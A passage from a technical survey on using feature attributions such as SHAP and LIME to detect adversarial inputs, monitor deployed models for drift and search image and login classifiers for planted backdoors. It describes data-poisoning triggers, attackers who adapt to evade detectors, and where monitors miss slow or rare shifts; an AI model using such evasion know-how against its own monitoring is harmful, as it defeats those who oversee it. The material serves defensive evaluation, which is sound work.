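These are by far the best numbers for any detector in this section, but there are several reasons to be careful with them. Sharma and colleagues write that they used only fingerprints of malicious records as the detector's input. If the 10,000 unaltered test records were also malicious, the 45 false alarms measure only how often the detector flags ordinary attacks, not how often it flags benign traffic, which is nearly all the traffic on a working network. Benign records presumably have quite different fingerprints, and an autoencoder trained without them might flag a large share of them.

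The altered records may also be too easy to detect. FGSM shifts features up or down by a fixed amount, and the stated threat model limits only the size of the change. Some features are indicators for protocols such as Telnet, so an altered record could contain a fractional indicator value that no real traffic would produce. Under PGD, the Telnet indicator rose from 37th to 10th in the SHAP ranking, and the time between packets rose from 33rd to 4th. A rule that rejects impossible records might catch many of these without SHAP. An attacker who has to send real packets would not produce the impossible values and might not produce the same fingerprints.

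The results also appear to contain an error. The paper lists the average SHAP value of every feature under each attack, and the FGSM and DeepFool columns are identical for all 39 features. Two different attacks would not produce identical averages, and the detector missed different numbers of records for each. Sharma and colleagues use these columns to describe how each attack changes the model's explanations, so that part of the analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

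### How many alarms would be real

A test with as many hostile inputs as clean ones makes a detector look far more useful than it would be in service. Precision depends on how common hostile inputs are, so it must be recalculated for real traffic. The false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, carries over from the test.

For the best MNIST threshold, assume that the test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. With 10,000 of each, a recall of 93.64% means 9,364 correct alarms. If those are 99.38% of all alarms, there are about 58 false ones, which is a false-positive rate of 0.58%. (With three times as many clean images as adversarial ones, the same precision would imply a third of that rate.)

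Now suppose that one input in 10,000 is hostile. If recall is r, the false-positive rate is f and the share of hostile inputs is p, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}=\frac{0.9364\times 0.0001}{0.9364\times 0.0001+0.00584\times 0.9999}\approx 0.016$$

If 100 of a million inputs were hostile, the detector would catch about 94 of them and flag about 5,840 clean inputs. Only 1.6% of its alarms would be real, compared with more than 99% in the test. If one input in 100 were hostile, about 62% of its alarms would be real.

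The fingerprint detector does only slightly better. Even if its false-positive rate of 0.45% held for benign traffic, a million records would produce about 4,500 false alarms, and only about 2.2% of alarms would be real. Raising its detection rate from 99.48% to 100% would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Testing on 10,000 clean records can't establish a rate that low, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.03%.

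An AUC is even less informative here, because it averages over thresholds that would raise too many false alarms for any team to handle. On one CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.964 against an attack that changes only a few pixels, close to that of the SHAP signatures. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 12% of the altered images. In the same million inputs, it would raise 12 real alarms and 10,000 false ones.

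Whether this rules out a detector depends on what happens after an alarm. Reviewing the 5,840 false alarms at ten minutes each would take an analyst nearly 1,000 hours. If the system instead requires a second proof of identity from those users, fewer than 1% of logins get an extra prompt, which many companies would accept. Attribution patterns are therefore easier to use as a trigger for a quick automatic check than as another source of alerts for analysts.

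### Attributions against simpler signals

Computing attributions for all traffic is worthwhile only if they detect more hostile inputs than the signals the defender already has. The obvious alternative is the network's activations, the values its neurons take while it processes the input.

For SHAP signatures, the comparison is particularly close. The neurons in the penultimate layer feed straight into the outputs. If the explained output for class j is a weighted sum of the activations, the SHAP value of neuron i is

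$$\phi_{ij}=w_{ij}\,(a_i-\bar a_i)$$

where a is the neuron's activation, ā is its average over the background data and w is the fixed weight connecting it to that class. The 640 scores are then just the 64 activations, shifted and multiplied by constants. Explaining the final probability instead makes the formula more complicated, but the scores still depend only on the activations. SHAP might arrange the information so that a small network learns from it more easily, but it can't add any.

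Fidel and colleagues did not train the same detector on the activations for comparison. They list published results for other detectors, including one that trains on activations and averages 87% accuracy, but those studies used different networks and attacks. Fidel and colleagues' results show that the penultimate layer contains signs of tampering, but not whether SHAP is needed to find them.

Yang and colleagues did compare their multi-layer detector with others that use activations. LID estimates how many directions the data varies in around an input, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations are from those typical of each class. The table gives the share of altered CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. The C&W attack keeps the overall change to an image small, and JSMA changes as few pixels as possible.

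| Network and attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Spread of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, C&W | 55% | 57% | 86% |
| ResNet, PGD | 52% | 41% | 96% |
| ResNet, JSMA | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| DenseNet, C&W | 30% | 48% | 33% |
| DenseNet, PGD | 51% | 3% | 99% |
| DenseNet, JSMA | 14% | 41% | 12% |

Attributions were far better against PGD on both networks. They had no advantage against JSMA and did much worse than the Mahalanobis detector on DenseNet. The JSMA result matters for security because JSMA is closest to what an attacker can do against a malware or login detector. For example, adding a few harmless-looking elements to a file changes only a few features.

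Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with detectors that use other signals, including MagNet, which tries to rebuild the image without computing attributions. On CIFAR-10, PASA's average AUC was 0.93 against MagNet's 0.79 on one network, but 0.80 against 0.79 on the other. On MNIST, MagNet led 0.94 to 0.83. PASA had its clearest lead on ImageNet, where MagNet was no better than guessing. Even there, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, PASA caught only 3.9% of one attack's images on one network.

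PASA also uses changes in the outputs, so its lead isn't all due to attributions. The paper's own mathematics suggests that the two signals overlap. For a network with a single layer and weights w, it derives that adding noise Δ to an input x changes the integrated gradients by roughly

$$\left|F(x+\Delta)-F(x)\right|\cdot\frac{\lVert\Delta\odot w\rVert_1}{\left|\langle\Delta,w\rangle\right|}$$

The first factor is the change in the output, which the detector can measure without attributions. The second depends on the noise and the weights but not on the image. In this simple case, the attributions therefore add no information about the image beyond the change in output. Deeper networks could behave differently, since the slope of their output varies more across inputs.

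The fingerprint study did not train the same autoencoder on the 39 traffic features themselves or on the intrusion model's activations, which would have been the most useful control. Its baseline was trained on adversarial examples from one attack, so the gap between the baseline and the SHAP-based autoencoder could come from how they were trained. A team that already has a detector can easily run this control, and should do so before computing SHAP values for every record.

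### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these studies tested attacks designed to fool only the original model. That's a reasonable first test, but an adaptive attacker has to fool both the model and the attribution detector, and would look for an altered input whose attribution scores also appear normal.

| Detector | Did the study test an attacker who knew about it? |
|---|---|
| SHAP signatures (Fidel and colleagues) | No, left to future work |
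| Spread across layers (Yang and colleagues) | No |
| Threshold on spread (Bhusal and colleagues) | No, though an expert they interviewed warned of it |
| PASA | Yes |
| SHAP fingerprints (Sharma and colleagues) | No |

Sharma and colleagues describe their attacker as having full access, by which they mean access to the intrusion model. The attacker's stated goal is to change that model's output, and the attacker doesn't have to keep the fingerprint normal. The low miss rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know that the fingerprint detector exists.

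Fidel and colleagues did not test their detector against adaptive attacks. They note that such a test would be difficult because the SHAP computation isn't differentiable, which rules out the most direct way of planning an attack. This difficulty helps explain why the test is missing, but it is only weak evidence that the detector would pass. They also write that leading defences have fallen short against advanced adaptive attacks.

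Some detectors fail even before an attacker adapts to them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which LID performed poorly against attacks that produced wrong answers with varying confidence. Their own detector did better than LID in that setting, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 25% of C&W images, down from 86%, even though it had trained on the same mixture of confidence levels and the attacker knew nothing about it.

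PASA provides the main experimental evidence on attackers who know about the detector. In its tests, the attacker had complete knowledge of both the model and the detector. The paper reports that PASA remained competitive and that evading both of its signals took more computation. This is encouraging, but the extra computation may not deter an attacker who can prepare the input offline and needs to succeed only once. Designers also rarely find the worst weakness in their own defence. Because attackers can manipulate explanations as well as predictions, an independent team should test whether an attacker can keep the attributions looking normal.

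A mathematical guarantee removes the need to guess what an attacker will try. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers one for ensembles that classify an input by voting, where each vote uses only a random group of the input's features. An attacker who changes a few features can alter only the votes of groups that contain at least one of them. To change the overall verdict, the attacker has to change enough of those votes, which pushes the changed features up the importance ranking. For a given limit on the number of changes, the method calculates the minimum number of changed features that must appear among the top-ranked features. If the limit is five and the minimum is three, at least three of the changed features will be among the top-ranked ones, whichever features the attacker chose.

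The guarantee applies only to this kind of ensemble and only up to the assumed number of changes. It also doesn't identify which inputs were altered, because every login or file has a list of top features, whether or not it was altered. An investigator who already suspected a particular login or file could use its list to see where to look for the alteration, but would need some other reason to suspect it.

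## Watching a deployed model for changes in what it relies on

Attribution drift is visible only across the scores of many inputs, so a team can watch for it without judging any single login. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an example from Google. In October 2019, a monitoring service alerted an engineer that one feature of a large recommendation model had suddenly lost importance. The feature came from another team, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many inputs. The model's accuracy had dropped sharply. After the engineer retrained the model, it relied on two other features instead, and its accuracy recovered.

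The alarm worked without anyone knowing the correct recommendations, which is useful in security because a team may not learn which logins were attacks until weeks or months later, if at all.

### Comparing average scores

The team starts with reference data, usually the training data or a past period of live data. It computes attributions for each input and averages their absolute values for each feature. It then repeats this for each new window of live data, such as a day or a week, and compares the results with the reference averages.

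Everything else has to stay the same, including the background rows, because a new baseline would change the scores. When one class is of special interest, such as fraud, Taly and Sato consider it reasonable to always explain that class's score, whichever class the model chose. Random sampling is also a problem. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, left LIME out of their monitoring tests because they could not have told drift from the randomness of its perturbed copies.

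In the original login model, with the empty login as the baseline, a new device gets an attribution of 0.10 without a large download and 0.35 with one. A large download gets 0.20 without a new device and 0.45 with one.

| | Reference month | Live week |
|---|---|---|
| Logins from a new device | 20% | 20% |
| Logins with a large download | 20% | 20% |
| Logins with both | 4% | 15% |
| Average score, new device | 0.0300 | 0.0575 |
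| Average score, large download | 0.0500 | 0.0775 |
| Average risk | 0.180 | 0.235 |

New devices and large downloads are as common as before, so checking each feature separately finds no change. The attributions rise because the two now tend to occur together, as they might if intruders were downloading data to their own machines. But the average risk also rises, and the team could have noticed that without SHAP.

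Averaging absolute attributions can also hide a change in sign. If a feature used to lower the risk score of most logins by 0.2 and now raises it by 0.2, its average absolute attribution stays the same.

### Scoring a change in the ranking

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a cloud tool for explaining models, reduces the comparison to one number, the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

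$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here m is the number of features, f_i is the feature in position i of the reference ranking, f'_i is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a is a feature's score in the reference data. The logarithm gives the top positions more weight. If the order hasn't changed, the result is 1.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the live order is C, A, B. The numerator is 0.2/1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.3/2 = 0.6655. The denominator is 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.7893. The NDCG is therefore 0.84, and Clarify automatically raises an alert because the value is below 0.90.

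| Live order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | No |
| A, C, B | 0.98 | No |
| B, A, C | 0.91 | No |
| B, C, A | 0.86 | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.84 | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.81 | Yes |

The threshold misses some changes that a team would want to know about. If the data feed for B broke and its score fell to zero, the live order would become A, C, B without triggering an alert. The live scores affect the NDCG only through their order, so A could also rise from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing it. In the login example, the new device's average score nearly doubles, but the large download still ranks first and the NDCG stays at 1. A team that uses this measure should also track each feature's average score.

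### What the cloud providers offer

Clarify closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announces the same for the service that runs these checks on a schedule. AWS points users to the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses, and to sample monitoring code. By default, the sample pipeline for batch predictions alerts when more than 30% of the input features drift, so a team that wants to monitor attributions has to add them.

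Google still offers attribution monitoring on Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists SHAP values among the measures in the newer version of the service, which is in preview. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* explains how to turn on attributions for models deployed to an endpoint. As Taly and Sato describe it, the service compares each feature's average absolute attribution with its baseline instead of using NDCG, and the customer sets a threshold for each feature. The difference is in the same units as the model's output, so a threshold of 0.02 on a login model means a change of two percentage points of risk in the feature's average absolute attribution.

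Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes a version that uses NDCG, also in preview. Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production work.

### Three kinds of change

A deployed model can stop working well in its environment because the inputs change, the correct answers for the same inputs change, or someone changes the model. Each of these changes affects feature attributions differently.

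**The inputs change.** Attributions can reveal, without labels, a change such as a company's move to a VPN, if the model uses the affected features. They can miss a change in a feature the model ignores, even when that feature affects the correct answer. Taly and Sato give an example with two yes-or-no features, where the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is present. The model uses only the first feature. It is always right in training, where the second feature is always absent, and always wrong in live use, where the second is always present. The second feature still scores zero, and the first feature's scores don't change. Counting how often the second feature occurs would have revealed the change.

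When the correct answers change but the recorded features don't, no test on inputs, outputs or attributions can detect the change without labels. For example, an intruder might take over a contractor's account and imitate the contractor's usual logins so well that every recorded feature is the same. The model would return the same outputs and SHAP would return the same scores, although some of these logins are now attacks.

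When the model is updated, the team can run the new version on the stored reference inputs and compare its attribution scores with the old ones. If the attribution method is exact and the background rows are the same, any difference must come from the model. This comparison needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse.

### Explanation shift

Averages discard most of the information in the scores. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps each input's full vector of SHAP values. The method trains a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors for validation data from those for new data. An AUC near 0.5 means the model treats the new data like the old. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' scores have changed.

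They also tested the idea on simulated data with 50,000 samples before and after each change.

| Simulated change | Tests on single inputs | Tests on outputs | Tests on SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features become correlated, in a model trained on their product | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| A feature irrelevant to the answer shifts | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two features exchange ranges, in a model that adds them | Would detect | Missed | Detected |

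("Would detect" is an inference: each feature's new values lie entirely outside its old range, so any reasonable test on the inputs would notice.)

The test on SHAP values was correct in all three cases, and neither of the other two tests was. But a team that ran both other tests would have caught the two changes that affected the model. Using attributions would have avoided the false alarm and shown which features were involved. A classifier trained on all the inputs together also detected the correlation, but it raised the same false alarm about the irrelevant feature. Mougan and colleagues report that their detector was more sensitive than the alternatives as the correlation grew, which is a better argument for it than the yes-or-no results.

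The advantage of monitoring SHAP scores over testing inputs one at a time also depends on the model. If the model is a weighted sum of its features, and SHAP fills in missing features independently, each feature's score is its own value, shifted and rescaled. Testing these scores one feature at a time therefore can't reveal a new correlation between features, which Taly and Sato list as a known limitation.

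Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data from elsewhere. The detector's AUC was lowest for California and highest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The high AUC shows that the model treated people in Puerto Rico differently, but not that it predicted their commutes less accurately.

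Mougan and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, from the same year, gives a longer treatment and includes a short proof that two inputs with different outputs must have different SHAP vectors. This follows from completeness, but SHAP vectors can also differ when the outputs are the same. The proof covers only full vectors, and a ranking of averages can stay the same while the outputs change, as in the login example.

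### Stable rankings on a failing model

Zafar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against relying on attribution rankings. They added noise to the test data for a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, and compared the average absolute Tree SHAP scores before and after. On one simulated data set, noise cut the random forest's AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but its top five features and their order did not change.

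If a login system's device check started to return random answers but still reported "new device" as often as before, the model would rely on that feature as heavily as ever. The feature's average attribution score could stay the same even though the feature no longer helped to find intruders.

Zafar and colleagues also added noise to the age and race features in COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. At the higher noise level, the random forest's false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the noise was added. A security team in a similar position could see false alarms nearly double for one group of users with no warning from the attributions.

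Tree SHAP's feature rankings did change in other tests. On crime data, stronger noise cut the random forest's AUC from 0.902 to 0.811, and only one of the top three features stayed in the top three. Some of the stable rankings were also correct. On household spending data, mild noise left the AUC at 0.87, so there was no change in the model's behaviour for a monitor to detect.

The study's only natural drift came from training on household spending from 2017–2019 and testing on 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The random forest's top five features stayed in the same order, but the gradient-boosted trees kept only two of theirs in the same positions. Both models lost some accuracy, the boosted trees more. The same drift can therefore trigger an alarm for one model and not another.

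Zafar and colleagues propose combining Tree SHAP with a test on the inputs, an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence, and a decision tree that imitates the model. The combination raised an alert in all 22 of their test settings, including one where the AUC stayed at 0.757. They acknowledge that they did not test for false alarms. They also fitted a new imitation tree to the drifted data, and small differences between samples can produce quite different trees. Comparing two samples without drift would show how much of the tree's apparent sensitivity is noise.

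### Rare attacks and slow shifts

A few hostile inputs barely move an average. In the earlier example, the altered login's browser string scored −0.75. If the browser string's average absolute score is usually 0.02, altering 100 logins in a million this way would raise that average by about 0.00007, or less than half a percent. Raising it to 0.05 would take about 41,000 altered logins of the million.

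Averaging over smaller groups helps somewhat. If 20 of those logins hit one customer with 1,000 logins a day, that customer's average would rise from 0.02 to nearly 0.035. But a small group's average varies more from day to day, and monitoring thousands of customers separately produces many more false alarms.

Whether the team notices a slow change depends on the reference it uses. If a feature's average score rises by 2% a week, it never differs much from the previous week's score, but after a year it is 2.8 times as high. An attacker who can send a steady stream of traffic could cause such a rise on purpose. A fixed reference would reveal it, but would also keep producing alarms about changes the team already knows are harmless, such as the VPN. Microsoft requires training data as the reference for attribution drift. Google Cloud allows either training data or past live data, and a team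 can run both comparisons.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Some alarms occur only because retraining has swapped the ranks of correlated features. In Google's case, the two features that replaced the broken one rose in importance because the repair had worked. Google Cloud suggests adding up the scores of related features and tracking the total. For a login model, the team could add each login's country and time zone scores before taking absolute values, so that a swap between the two has little effect on the total.

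Google Cloud's list of common causes also includes changes to logging and to other models that supply features, and an attack can look like either. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in SHAP scores helped identify the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasting. However, supply-chain forecasting doesn't usually involve an opponent who benefits from a wrong diagnosis.

A security team can narrow down the cause by running the current model on the stored reference inputs. If the scores have changed, someone has changed the model or the software that explains it. If they haven't, the cause is in the live inputs, and the team can look for missing values, new formats and recent changes to the data feeds. It can then check whether the change affects everyone, as a browser update would, or only a few accounts. If only a few are affected, an analyst still has to examine their logins to find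 out whether the owners made them.

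## Searching a model for backdoors and spurious cues

If someone planted a backdoor in a model before it was deployed, the reference scores for drift monitoring already come from the backdoored model. Comparing later scores with them can't reveal the backdoor until someone uses the trigger, and a few uses barely change an average, so the team has to examine the model itself.

Backdoors are also a good way to test attribution methods, because a researcher who plants one knows which part of the input changed the verdict. The usual technique is data poisoning, which means adding the trigger to a small share of the training inputs and relabelling them as the class the attacker wants. For an image x, a trigger pattern Δ and a mask M that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

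$$x'=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot\Delta$$

The backdoored model classifies x correctly but assigns x' to the attacker's class. The two images differ only where M is 1, so an explanation of x' should have its high scores there, and the researcher can check whether it does.

### Highlighting a trigger and discovering one

This test measures whether a method can highlight a trigger in an input that contains it. A defender often has to find a trigger that appears in none of the available inputs, and feature scores can't do that.

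Suppose the login model that approves any session with one odd browser string matches a clean model on every other login. If LIME or Kernel SHAP perturbs an ordinary login and none of the copies contains the string, both models return the same outputs and so get the same attribution scores. The scores could differ if the background rows included the string, but a small random sample would probably miss it.

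Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make the same point about every tool that depends on a data set. They add that a user who has inputs containing the trigger may learn as much from checking how the model handles them as from the tool. For example, an analyst could notice without SHAP that the model gave a login from a new device with a large download a risk score near zero.

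### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label photographs "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Four responded to a visual style, such as a jaguar-skin texture across the whole image, and four to an object naturally in the photograph, such as a fork.

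They tested attribution methods only on the patches, whose exact position they knew. They ran 16 methods on 100 images that contained a patch and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the scores and the patch's mask. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and doesn't use the model.

Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks tested. LIME, plain gradients and Shapley value sampling, which averages over a random sample of joining orders, did modestly better on average. Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were not listed among the methods that improved on it.

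These results are poor, given that every image contained the trigger. But pixel-by-pixel correlation is a strict measure. A method that outlined the emoji but also scattered high scores across the rest of the image would get a low correlation, even though a person might spot the emoji at once. The researchers also ran the methods without tuning them, and careful tuning might have improved some of the results.

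### Why other benchmarks picked different winners

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven methods, including LIME and occlusion but not SHAP, on 36 backdoored image classifiers. Half had one trigger, a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The others each had eight triggers, each with a different target class.

One study tested attribution methods on 36 image classifiers with backdoors. It measured how much a box around the region each method highlighted overlapped with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original image and counted how often the classifier returned to the right class, which it called the recovery rate. No method was clearly best on overlap, but LIME had the best recovery rate for 22 of the 36 classifiers.

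LIME can have a high recovery rate even when its overlap with the trigger is low. For one classifier with differently shaped triggers in the corner of the image, its average overlap was 0.18 but its recovery rate was 100%. A box with five or six times the trigger's area would produce this result if it contained the whole trigger. Such a box is good enough for cleaning the image, but gives an investigator only a rough idea of what the trigger is. Lin and colleagues write that LIME often found the entire trigger, but its average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across the 36 classifiers.

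Occlusion did much worse than in the test by Casper and colleagues. On one network with a 60-pixel square at random positions, it had an overlap of 0.10 and a recovery rate of 9%. When the square was always in the corner, these rose to 0.54 and 45%. Lin and colleagues explain that occlusion moves its window across the image in fixed steps, which may not line up with a trigger at a random position. Window size probably matters too. If the window covers only part of a large trigger, the rest may still produce the attacker's class, so the output barely changes. Occlusion fails in the same way when two log entries can each trigger an alarm. Casper and colleagues used patches of about the same size on a closely related network, so the studies probably got different results for occlusion because they used different settings and measured success differently.

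*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduces BackX, the newest of the three benchmarks. BackX covers nine methods that use a network's internals. It leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion because they take a lot of computation and are, in the researchers' view, unreliable. Its triggers are patterns blended into the image and invisible changes that differ from image to image. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with those of the clean image and checks whether the network still predicts the attacker's class. Gradient-based methods tended to do best, while integrated gradients and its relatives were more consistent across data sets.

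| | Casper and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | BackX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 16, including LIME and versions of SHAP | 7, including LIME but not SHAP | 9, without LIME, SHAP or occlusion |
| Triggers | Four patches | Squares and small patterns | Blended and invisible patterns |
| Measure | Correlation with the mask | Overlap and recovery | Loss of the attacker's class, and share of the trigger found |
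| Best method | Occlusion | None on overlap, LIME on recovery | Gradient-based methods |

BackX therefore provides no evidence against LIME or occlusion. It also shows that results depend on the settings, since gradient-based methods located triggers better on all three data sets when the researchers ignored the sign of the scores. Casper and colleagues correlated scores between −1 and 1 with the mask, so a method that gave the patch large negative scores would have been rated lower.

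In BackX, more visible triggers were no easier to locate with attributions. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a highly visible trigger without adjusting its weights very finely, so the attribution scores don't concentrate on it. If that is right, a defender can't assume that attributions will clearly reveal a backdoor just because its trigger is easy to see.

All three benchmarks use images with thousands of pixels. Highlighting a trigger should be easier in a login record with ten named features, where a method only has to rank the odd browser string near the top. The methods may also rank differently on login data than they did on images.

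### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

An attacker eventually has to send the trigger to the model, and at that moment the defender has an input that contains it. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, use this in a detector that needs no examples of the trigger. It has three steps:

1. Deep SHAP scores the features of the incoming image.
2. A one-class classifier, trained only on the scores of clean images, decides whether the scores look unusual.
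3. If they do, the detector cuts out the features that score more than two standard deviations above the average and inserts them into 100 clean images from other classes. If more than half of these switch to the suspicious class, it reports a trigger.

For the login model, the last step would be to copy the odd browser string into 100 logins that the model rates as risky and check whether it now approves them. This tests the backdoor directly, so Deep SHAP is needed only to find candidate strings.

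Kiourti and colleagues tested the detector on about 400 backdoored networks that classify images of digits, clothing, traffic signs and small photographs. It caught 97% of images with a fixed trigger and 98.7% of those whose trigger varied in appearance and position. STRIP, a detector that superimposes other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, caught between 26% and 88% of images with a fixed trigger, depending on the data set.

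The detector can also score the outputs of the network's inner layers instead of the pixels. It starts with the pixels and moves to deeper layers if it finds nothing. The table shows the share of images flagged with each approach.

| Images | Pixel scores only | Inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Square trigger, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Square trigger, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Trigger spread across the image | 67.8% | 97.6% |
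| Photo filter as trigger | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth change to the whole image | 0% | 98.8% |
| Clean images (false alarms) | 2.8% | 14.7% |

Pixel scores, the kind of attribution that SHAP and LIME users normally see, were useless against triggers that alter the whole image slightly. Scores from inner layers did detect them, but with about five times as many false alarms, and not every layer worked. In one set of traffic-sign networks, layer 12 exposed 99% of the triggered images and layer 20 exposed almost none.

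False alarms are the main obstacle to using this detector. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.5% for digits to 28% for clothing, and averaged 15.5% for networks with fixed triggers. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real. Some false alarms are probably hard to avoid because legitimate features can also switch other inputs to a class. For example, copying a familiar device into a risky login may well get the login approved, even though the device isn't a backdoor. The detector also takes about 91 times as long as the network takes to make a prediction.

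Kiourti and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on the last layer's activations instead of their attributions, a control missing from the study of SHAP fingerprints for network traffic. The activation-based classifier caught 63–76% of triggered images, compared with at least 99% for the attribution-based one, and flagged at least as many clean images.

The attribution classifier was a weak filter. Its settings let it flag up to 70% of clean images as unusual, and it flagged about that many. When the researchers skipped the classifier on 23 traffic-sign networks and applied the insertion test to every image, the false-alarm rate rose only from 12.7% to 19.1%, and detection improved slightly. Most of the detector's accuracy therefore comes from the insertion test, which queries the model with the features that Deep SHAP picked out.

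### Recognising a backdoored model from clean inputs

A company deciding whether to deploy a model it has bought needs to check for a backdoor before an attacker uses the trigger. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this using only clean inputs. The method scores the network's neurons, so it avoids the limit on methods that only query the model.

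The method scores how much each neuron in the penultimate layer contributes to a class that the network did not choose. For a photograph of a stop sign, that class might be "speed limit". Sikka and colleagues found that neurons responding to a trigger often also respond to ordinary features of the attacker's class. These neurons can therefore get high scores for that class even when the trigger is absent.

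The method ranks the neurons for each class and raises their activations, a few neurons at a time, to twice the layer's highest activation. In a backdoored network, raising only a few neurons causes many inputs to be classified as the attacker's class, so accuracy falls more abruptly than in a clean network. A second network, trained on examples of both kinds, uses these accuracy curves to classify the model as backdoored or clean.

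Sikka and colleagues tested the method on nearly 4,000 networks, about half of them backdoored. Most came from TrojAI, a public collection released by two US government agencies. They compared it with Cassandra, which relies on a network's sensitivity to adversarial changes, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. The table gives each method's AUC.

| Networks | Attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
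|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (810) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 (1,000) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 (1,104) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 (1,008) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The attributions in the table come from integrated gradients. Sikka and colleagues leave Shapley values to future work, so these results are evidence for attribution in general and not for SHAP.

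The method did much worse as the networks and triggers became more varied. In round 2, a version of it had an AUC of 0.95 for backdoors that affected every class of input, but 0.55, which is close to guessing, for those that affected only one. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would probably choose a narrow backdoor, such as one that approves the odd browser string for a single customer. Training the method's final stage also takes hundreds of networks already known to be clean or backdoored, which a company with one login model would have to build itself. Even when the method correctly flags a model, the result shows only that the model probably has a backdoor and doesn't identify the trigger.

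### Cues that nobody suspects

Even without an attacker, a model can learn to rely on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Explanations have exposed such cues, including paper size in the PDF malware detector. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations can still expose a cue when the user doesn't know what it might be.

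The researchers trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They called a classifier spurious if adding the cue switched more than 85% of images from other classes to that class, and normal if no cue switched more than 10%. They compared explanations of both kinds of classifier using four gradient-based attribution methods, including integrated gradients, but did not test LIME or SHAP.

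When the tester knew about the cue and explained images that contained it, attributions could pick out the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Attributions for images without the cue could not conclusively separate classifiers that relied on it from normal ones. A defender who looks for a backdoor by explaining ordinary logins has the same problem.

Attributions could also raise false alarms by highlighting a tag in a classifier that did not rely on it. The edge detector is therefore a sensible comparison for the trigger tests, since a method that highlights anything with sharp edges will find many visible triggers without revealing what the model uses.

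Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers warned only one of two groups that there might be spurious cues. Some participants saw attributions, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the problem. Among those who were warned, only a method that tests for a concept named in advance helped, and only when the cues were visible.

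*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing types of explanation when the cue is unknown and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective. But a person may still struggle to notice a measurable difference between explanations of a faulty model and a sound one, especially on a security team that has no sound version to compare with.

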